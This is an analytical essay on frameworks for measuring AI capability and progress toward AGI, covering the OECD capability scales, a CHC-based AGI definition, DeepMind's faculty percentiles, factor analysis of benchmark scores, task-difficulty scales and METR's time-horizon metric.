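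The creativity rating thus depends on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. The OECD's examples of level 3 tasks include winning video games with unexpected strategies, which is close to what AlphaZero does. They also include arguing a point successfully in a political debate and composing an installation out of visual art, music and interactive elements, which AlphaZero can't do. A reader who sees a creativity rating of 3 will probably picture a system more like an artist than a game-playing program.

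Problem solving has the opposite pattern, with older technology ahead. The scale, by Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, depends largely on how much of a problem's setup is left to the AI.

| Level | What the system has to work with |
|---|---|
| 1 | a fully specified problem, in equations or logical constraints |
| 2 | a problem stated in the usual abstractions of a field such as engineering or medicine |
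| 3 | a problem described in everyday language, which the system must put into structured form |
| 4 | a complex social situation, in which the system must notice the problem for itself |
| 5 | an unstructured real-world problem that involves several fields and interacts with other problems |

*Symbolic* systems, which apply explicit rules to formal statements, are at level 2. They include planners, which can organise logistics better than any person, and model checkers, which verify that a design meets its specification. Language models accept problems in everyday language, as level 3 requires. But the experts found these models so brittle that they rated them at level 1 for the kinds of problem the models could handle. They judged the preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, the same way. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) leaves later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and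 DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition.

The levels are supposed to run from easy to hard for AI, but what is hard depends on the type of AI. A language model that handles everyday wording but makes mistakes in formal logic has some of the abilities in level 3 without having mastered level 1. OpenAI's stages had a similar problem with AlphaFold.

Two systems can also reach the same level with different strengths. GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong social memory and can solve much harder social problems than AIBO, but it has no body and no sense of identity. AIBO has a body, basic perception of people and some identity.

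Taken together, the nine ratings don't describe any system that existed in 2024, though they could be read as describing one that was somewhat below human level at everything. The actual systems included a chatbot that could not lift objects and a factory arm that could not hold a conversation. Even for language models, the table has no rating in three of the nine domains.

Rating the best system of each kind suits the OECD's original purpose, because an employer can buy a robotic arm and a chatbot without waiting for one machine that does both jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* has since compared the ratings with the requirements of occupations.

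It is less suitable for deciding whether AGI has arrived. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Nine separate systems, each at level 5 in one domain, would meet that condition as written, though few people would call them a general intelligence. This scenario is less likely than it sounds because the domains overlap. A robot at level 5 in robotic intelligence would need advanced reasoning, highly developed social skills and the ability to interpret vague instructions, so it would already be fairly general. Still, forecasters who mean that a single system must reach level 5 on every scale should say so.

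### The case for expert judgement

In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD gives the example of o1's score of 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects. Hardly anyone outside the field can say what this score means, or whether a system with that score is ready for use throughout the economy. Existing tests also provide little evidence of whether AI can manage a classroom of rowdy children, place a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract.

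A profile that covers only what is easy to test will probably make AI look more capable than it is, because researchers tend to build tests for things that systems can at least partly do. For abilities that have no test yet, asking specialists seems better than leaving a blank, provided that readers know which ratings rest on expert judgment instead of test results.

The highest level at which AI is robust varies by domain, and the evidence is most thorough for vision. The OECD took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring ones that worked fairly robustly, and placed each on its vision scale. Half were at level 2 and many of the rest at levels 1 and 3. Three were at level 4 and none at level 5. The OECD also assessed 32 component skills, such as detecting motion or locating an object, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers.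 The two exercises gave similar results, and the OECD concluded that level 3 was the highest at which AI was robust. Because the sample favoured strong applications, it can't show how good a typical one was, but it was a reasonable sample for finding the best.

For metacognition, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen estimated how much self-monitoring and critical thinking each question in three benchmarks demanded, and compared those estimates with how well language models did. This is closer to measurement than most of the other scales are.

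For other scales, the experts had less evidence. The expert who wrote the manipulation scale found 11 benchmark tasks, but no benchmark that fully covered levels 4 or 5. Few tests deal with social interaction in its full complexity, and none covers creativity as a whole, so the experts on those scales worked mainly from examples of existing systems. For robotic intelligence, the team combined a literature review with workshops and interviews to find a consensus. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory comes from an analysis of what systems are designed to store, retrieve and learn. Such an analysis is a reasonable basis for concluding that a model can't remember yesterday's conversation, but it is weak evidence of how well the model uses what it remembers.

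The published ratings don't reflect these differences. The 3 for vision and the 2 for social interaction look equally certain in a table, but a surprising new system should change one's mind about the social interaction rating much more readily.

The OECD also argues that human abilities stay roughly fixed while benchmarks become outdated. Written levels do have an advantage here, because when systems master one test of dialogue, the experts can look for a harder one without changing the descriptor. A benchmark score has no standard separate from the test, so replacing the test means starting a new series.

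But the meaning of words can also change. Manipulation robots at level 2 cope with "low to moderate clutter", and those at level 3 with moderately cluttered environments. Someone who has watched robots improve for five years may have a different idea of moderate clutter, even though human hands haven't changed.

### Levels drawn around the AI of the day

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD says is an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The experts listed the main steps in each domain, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels, so current systems were bound to end up somewhere in the middle. The ratings therefore don't by themselves show that AI was about halfway to human ability in every domain.

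A middling rating in the year a scale is written is little evidence of how far AI has come. If a group like the one behind the OECD's 2025 scale had written a language scale in 2010, it might have put keyword search at level 1, decent translation at level 3 and a fluent essay on any subject at level 5. The best systems of 2010 would have rated around the middle of that scale. GPT-4o also rated around the middle of the OECD scale, although it was vastly more capable than those systems.

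This method also makes AI's abilities look more even across domains than they are. If each domain's scale is built around the AI in that domain, AI that is close to human ability in one domain and far from it in another can be rated 3 in both. The OECD expects AI to advance at different rates in different domains and wants to track those differences, but its first ratings are poorly suited to showing how large the differences already were.

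The objection doesn't affect the finding that AI was below level 5 in every domain, because that level is defined by what people can do. If the experts were right about the systems of 2024, those systems fell short of full human ability in every domain, regardless of where the lower levels are drawn. The OECD makes the stronger claim that AI was "well behind humans across all scales". That may well have been true, but a rating of 3 out of 5 can't establish it, because the last two steps could be large or small.

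The objection doesn't apply in the same way to later ratings. If the OECD keeps its descriptors unchanged and a future panel raises language from 3 to 4, that panel believes AI can do things on the 2025 list that it couldn't do before. These later changes are more useful for forecasting than the starting values.

Another difficulty is that the upper levels describe what AI couldn't yet do, so they partly reflect what bothered researchers about the systems of the time. Level 5 in language requires a system to learn continuously, with no separate rounds of consolidation. This requirement reflects a sensible criticism of language models, which learn mostly in large training runs, but continuous learning isn't obviously part of using language as well as a person does. Under the "all" rule, a system that wrote, listened, joked and argued as well as anyone would miss level 5 if its developers retrained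 it every night. The same descriptor requires a system to pick up any language on the fly from small datasets, which would be a remarkable talent in a human.

Some examples at the top level seem too easy. The OECD's descriptor for level 5 in metacognition covers complex trade-offs between goals, resources and skills, and long-term tasks that one may have to delegate or abandon. In its example, an assistant must find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar, and e-mail it to Jason. The assistant must judge which names are similar enough and whether it can get into the e-mail system. This takes some self-knowledge, but a system could do it reliably and still be very bad at managing a year-long project. A panel that went by the example would give a 5 much sooner than one that went by the descriptor.

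### The consciousness scale that the OECD left out

The team also drafted a scale for consciousness, which the OECD included in its technical report but not in the beta release. Bortolaso (2025) counts it as one of ten indicators in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on a European Union website about digital skills, but the November 2024 ratings cover only nine.

Leaving consciousness out makes the scales easier to apply, whatever the OECD's reasons were. Two systems might do exactly the same things although only one was conscious, and a panel that rates performance could not tell them apart. Morris and colleagues kept consciousness out of their definition of AGI for a related reason. The OECD's published scales still have a similar problem in creativity, where Level 5 requires intentionality, authenticity and intrinsic goals. A panel can judge whether a novel is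 good enough to become an international bestseller, but it would find it much harder to establish that the system wrote the novel because it wanted to.

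## Scores on tests given to both people and machines

The OECD's experts relied on judgement where no suitable test for AI existed. But psychologists have spent more than a century building tests of human ability, and researchers can give many of the same tasks to machines. They can then compare a system's score with people's scores without needing a panel to judge, for example, how much clutter counts as moderate.

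*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to define AGI and score two models. A Google DeepMind team has since proposed a more demanding procedure but gave no scores for real systems. Both start from research on how human abilities divide into categories.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Someone who is good at finding the next number in a series is usually also good at finding the next shape in a pattern. Psychologists look for such regularities by giving the same people many short tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, uses these results to sort human abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face or scanning a picture for a detail. The middle layer contains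 broad abilities, which each cover several narrow ones. They include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they build up over time. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition. They note that almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one moved towards it in the late 1990s and 2000s.

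"A Definition of AGI" counts an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, gives each one 10% of the total score, and describes tasks that test it. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI. The score leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure mental ability, not the quality of a machine's sensors and motors.

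| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | explain how real and nominal interest rates differ | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a two-week trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
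| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | pick the flat shape that can't be folded into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | | 27 | 57 |

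Each domain's ten points are split among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people know. It got only two of the four points for induction and missed the single point for adaptation, which tests whether a system can infer a hidden sorting rule from simple feedback on its guesses.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from tasks with images or sound on which GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. A good part of the improvement therefore came from handling new kinds of input and output. This makes GPT-5 broader, as the definition intends, but it is a different kind of progress from better reasoning.

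The score gives no credit for exceeding the human standard. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 reads, writes and does arithmetic much faster than people. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) These three skills are worth one point each, and GPT-4 had already earned all three points, so both models score 3 for speed. GPT-5 was too slow at the tasks worth the other seven points, such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse.

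Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they kept nothing from one session to the next. Users can partly get round this by giving a model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and unlikely to work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning uses of a strength to make up for a weakness. Web search is another example, because it can hide how unreliably a model recalls facts from its training.

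### How to read 57%

Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, which is right as a count of points, but their analysis implies that some points are much harder to earn than others. They expected ordinary research and engineering to supply most of the missing skills. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But they thought the ten points for memory storage would require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Those ten points could therefore take longer than the other 33 missing points, or one discovery could add most of the ten at once.

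Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note attached to his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The forecast is fairly specific, but it needs a named grader, because one grader might give a model 96% and another might give it 93%. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which lets graders use the best tests available at the time, and they accept that different people may grade the same system differently.

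In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was a year old by then, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to how the systems of 2026 would do.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

The definition describes a well-educated adult, but it isn't based on a sample of such adults who all took the same tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) count it among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their team at Google DeepMind included Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of "Levels of AGI", which had left the choice of tests to others.

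The DeepMind framework divides cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which combine several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | producing text, speech, movement and computer actions |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | gaining knowledge and skills from experience or instruction |
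| Memory | keeping and retrieving information, including general knowledge |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | planning, resisting impulses, switching approach |
| Problem solving (composite) | finding solutions within particular fields |
| Social cognition (composite) | understanding social situations and responding well |

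Burnell and colleagues' list differs from the CHC list in several ways. It gives social cognition its own entry, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over knowledge, vision and reasoning. Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They leave out creativity because people disagree about how to define it and whether a given product is good, though they include related skills such as mental flexibility.

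Their procedure has three stages.

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. Give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.
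3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system above the median in all ten to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on each faculty. They would still want further checks on such a system, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

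These percentiles differ from those in "Levels of AGI", which compares a system with adults who already have the skill in question. Most adults can't program, so a mediocre programmer would rank high in a general sample and low among programmers.

Giving people the same tools as the system makes the comparison fairer, but it can change what the test measures. If both can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for instance, the test no longer measures memory. Burnell and colleagues think testers will have to settle this trade-off separately for each test.

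They illustrate the procedure with three invented systems. To apply it to real ones, testers would need better tests of several faculties, and DeepMind ran a competition to get them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had a month from 17 March 2026 to build tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, and results were due on 1 June.

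*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry that tests planning by asking a model to assign employees to shifts. Software can compute the best possible schedule, so each answer is scored from 0 to 100 against it. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots. The models averaged 81.5 on the small problems, 58.3 on the medium ones and 28.6 on the large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall, scoring 100, 98.9 and 53.8 on the three sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall but beat the second- and third-place models on the large problems.

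This test shows quite precisely where each model's planning starts to fail, but it compares models with a perfect schedule rather than with people. DeepMind's third stage would also require giving the problems to a sample of adults. Few of them would get far with 3,360 slots by hand, so at that size a model could do badly against the perfect schedule and still outperform nearly everyone.

### Factor analysis and human intelligence

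The CHC theory rests on *factor analysis*, which starts from the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together in an exact straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Factor analysis then looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would account for these correlations. If every pair of tests correlates positively, a single general factor can account for much of the pattern.

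A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, this sum captures (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance. For five tests, that share is 52% when *r* is 0.4 and 90% when *r* is 0.875.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that psychologists have since found that a single component, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores, that versions of *g* from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, job performance and health. A person's overall score is therefore informative, because someone who does well on a few tests will probably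 do fairly well on others they haven't taken.

This is true whether or not *g* corresponds to any single thing in the brain. One old alternative is that every test uses many small mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests share some of them.

The correlations also affect what DeepMind's profiles mean. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. Suppose that human scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would then beat only about one person in eleven on all ten, and about one in eleven would beat it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, each figure would be about one in a thousand.

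### Correlations among AI systems

AI systems' scores correlate even more strongly than people's. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that, according to Krakauer, accounted for about 66% of the variance. They also estimated that 94% of the variation in total scores reflects the general factor, compared with between 80% and 90% in studies of people.

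More recent studies also find that a single factor explains most of the variance in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, though its data support up to three factors. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

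Ilić and Gignac declined to conclude that machines have general intelligence to a greater degree than people do, partly because the benchmarks they used were fairly similar. They would expect true AGI to be evident in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. They also note that models don't get tired or lose concentration, which makes their scores more reliable and can raise the correlations between tests. The 156-model study likewise interprets its result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

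Krakauer adds that AI models aren't like a random sample of people. Developers build each one to improve on its predecessors, train many of them on overlapping text from the internet, and tune them for well-known benchmarks. As a result, old models are bad at most things and new ones are good at most things. When he removed the trend in each benchmark over time, the general component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Time therefore explains part of the pattern, but models released around the same time still tend to be either good or bad at most things.

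Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from just four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change.

He also removes the general component from the five-benchmark data and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as further evidence of specialisation. This is much weaker evidence than it looks. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the remaining scores vary about equally on each benchmark, their average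 correlation must be about −0.25, whether or not models specialise.

### Why a general factor doesn't imply a human-like profile

Even a very strong general factor among AI systems wouldn't show that their abilities fit together as human abilities do. Suppose three models and a typical adult get these scores.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
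| Model C | 80 | 20 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 90 |

The two sets of model scores have a correlation of 1, so one factor accounts for all the variation among the models. Yet every model is better than the adult at mathematics and far worse at visual puzzles. Factor analysis does not show this because it uses only each model's difference from the average model. A strong general factor among machines is therefore compatible with a jagged profile compared with people.

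GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage are a real case of such a profile. With people, high marks in mathematics would be a reason to expect at least a passable memory. The correlations among AI benchmarks couldn't have warned anyone about this gap, because a test on which every system scores zero can't correlate with anything. The same problem arises when every system gets full marks, as eight models did on a 50-question knowledge test in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025). (It also asserts that the general factor in machines shares nothing with human *g*, but its supporting formula only lists possible causes of the machine factor.)

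So the justification for giving people a general score applies only partly to models. A model's results on some benchmarks help predict how it will rank against other models on similar benchmarks, but they don't show that it can do everything that people with the same results can do.

Psychologists call the formal condition for that kind of comparison *measurement invariance*. In a simple version, a person's score on a test item equals a baseline, plus the person's ability multiplied by a weight, plus random error. If the item has the same baseline and weight in two groups, members with equal ability have equal expected scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must check for measurement invariance before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

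The condition has failed for personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports on three language models that were given a standard questionnaire about five personality traits. The models tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites, and their answers didn't group into the five traits as people's answers do. This happened even where the usual check for consistency among answers gave good results. Ability tests might fare better because they have correct answers, but this result is a good reason to check them too.

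### The domains as a checklist

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that this matters little, because they use the domains as a checklist. If a well-educated adult can remember yesterday's conversation and an AI system can't, the system falls short of that adult, whatever the correlations among its other abilities. Khoja and Hiscott value the CHC framework mainly as a way to pinpoint missing skills. Burnell and colleagues call their list a practical starting point. They assume nothing about how a system works inside, and they expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines and that machines will have some that humans lack.

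This reply is convincing about failures. The less we can infer about machine abilities from human ones, the more we need a checklist. A psychologist can skip some tests because the others predict their results, but someone testing an AI system has to check each domain separately. The reply does not justify adding the domain scores into a total, though. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total can hide a critical weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

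A failed item can also mislead readers about which skill a model lacks. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models of 2025 did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that uses visual patterns. When the same models got the puzzles as written descriptions, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The test is supposed to measure reasoning, but these models seem to have had more trouble seeing the patterns than reasoning about them. A checklist that marked them down for reasoning would lead their developers to work on the wrong problem.

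A pass on a test item can be hard to interpret, because a short test is meant to represent a wider ability. A person who learns the hidden rule in a card-sorting game can probably adapt to other hidden rules, but a model may have learned the game from descriptions in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat success on a given set of questions as usually necessary but not sufficient for having the ability, and recommend trying reworded questions as well.

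A checklist can also be incomplete. Factor analysis finds abilities in which people differ, so it will hardly detect one that nearly all adults have to the same degree. A machine could lack such an ability and still pass every item on a list based only on differences in human test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including tasks almost anyone can do, such as remembering a grocery list. DeepMind's list is probably safer in this respect because it also draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Studying a patient who has lost one ability and kept the rest can reveal an ability that all healthy people share.

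## Scales built from the difficulty of tasks

A percentage score depends on the test as well as the test-taker, so it falls when testers add harder questions. Some researchers therefore rate each task for difficulty, measure how a system's success rate falls as the tasks get harder, and place the system at the difficulty where it succeeds about half the time. High jump competitions rank athletes in a similar way, by the height they can clear rather than the share of jumps they complete.

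A scale built from the difficulty of tasks can extend past human level, because tasks can keep getting harder. It also doesn't need a panel to judge the systems, although someone still has to judge the tasks.

### Eighteen kinds of demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate written questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and working out what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are *atypicality* (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet) and *volume*, which depends on how long a competent person would need. They separately rate how hard the answer is to guess.

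Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and three example tasks per level. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab quotes examples from the spatial reasoning scale. Copying text between documents is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. The same question can have very different levels on different scales. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must work out where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

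Volume has its own scale, since a question can be hard just because it is long. A question that asks for ten simple additions takes no more arithmetical skill than a question that asks for one. But if it is marked correct only when all ten sums are right, a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get the question right only about 60% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

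The test set has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and rating each question on all 18 scales takes 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so doing it all by hand would take roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Zhou and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, which received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. As a check, five of the authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each, and settled their larger differences in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their authors do, but not that the rubrics put the right tasks at level 4.

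### Reading an ability off a success curve

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on one scale using only the questions that have no higher level of demand on any other scale. They plot the system's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped *logistic* curve, and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the system's ability.

For example, Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. It should correctly answer about half the questions at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its accuracy on the roughly 3,800 questions behind this estimate was 62%. If the testers included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at level 5 would not change. Testing other models would not change the ability score either, since it comes from this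 model's results alone.

Separating difficulty from accuracy can also clear up some disputes. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), about a study published in *Nature*, attributes contradictory claims about whether AI can reason to tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

### Predicting success on new questions

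If the ratings capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to predict the model's success from each question's 19 ratings. They compared these predictors with one that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the question's full text.

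The first figure for each predictor in the table is the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong; random guessing would score 0.5. The figure in brackets is the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual success rates. Both figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
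|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

The ratings are better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures on unfamiliar tasks, where a prediction is most useful, but no better on familiar ones. Even on unfamiliar tasks the predictions are only modestly accurate, since a value of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order about one time in four. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the value on new benchmarks was 0.71, partly because the test set had few questions that were difficult for it.

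These results support the order of the levels but provide very little evidence about the size of the steps between them. A decision tree uses cut-offs, such as "logical reasoning above level 3", so renumbering level 5 as level 10 would leave its predictions practically unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues designed the scales as ratio scales, not just ordinal ones, so level 6 is meant to be twice as demanding as level 3. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, so the share who succeed falls tenfold with each level, from everyone at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 5. The rule began as an observation about knowledge, based on how many people finish each stage of education, and they extended it to the other scales by judgement. It does not cover level 0, since no question can be easier than one that everybody answers.

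Romero and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give these scales a firmer basis. They estimate the share *p* of the world's population that would answer each question correctly and define the question's level as −log *p*, so a question everyone can answer has level zero. Few tests have been taken by anything close to a representative sample of the world's population, so they use a language model to adjust the results for demographic differences. The Policy Lab, which had access to some of their data, thought this extrapolation too fragile to rely on. Even if it works, each step up the scale represents the same proportional drop in the share of people who can answer, and one step may be trivial for a machine and the next very hard.

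Another limit is that the scale is open-ended but no question in the set is rated above level 5. The Policy Lab looked at 21 models and found that at least one had passed level 5 in every group of dimensions. The highest ability scores are therefore extrapolated from how reliably a model answers questions well within its reach. The fitted curve also includes an artificial point that sets success to zero at level 20 and carries half of the total weight. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10+, which would need much harder questions.

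### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, a single measure instead of 18. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. They put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

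METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks this produced no usable figure, so METR used an expert's value. Counting only successes probably makes some hard tasks look shorter, because the average excludes people who got stuck. The AI system then attempts the same task several times, and how long it takes doesn't matter.

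The last step is to fit a logistic curve, this time to the logarithm of task length. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of its odds of success by 0.6. Its chance of success *p* on a task of *t* minutes is given by

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0.6 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ *t*).

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes.

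| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an hour's work can be handed over unchecked. An employer who needs 99% reliability would be limited to tasks of 18 seconds, if the curve holds that far from its midpoint. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, also notes the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

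A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of hour-long tasks, but it is likely to be dependable on some and hopeless at others, rather than to have an even chance on each. Its user can't tell which are which from the horizon alone. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the task's length, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

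The current set also has few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In October, they were still using the 228 tasks and thought it would be difficult to exceed the current maximum of about 30 hours. Long tasks are expensive to build, and each one occupies several engineers for days.

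### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

Duration has a fixed unit and a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but it may not be twice as hard for a person or a machine.

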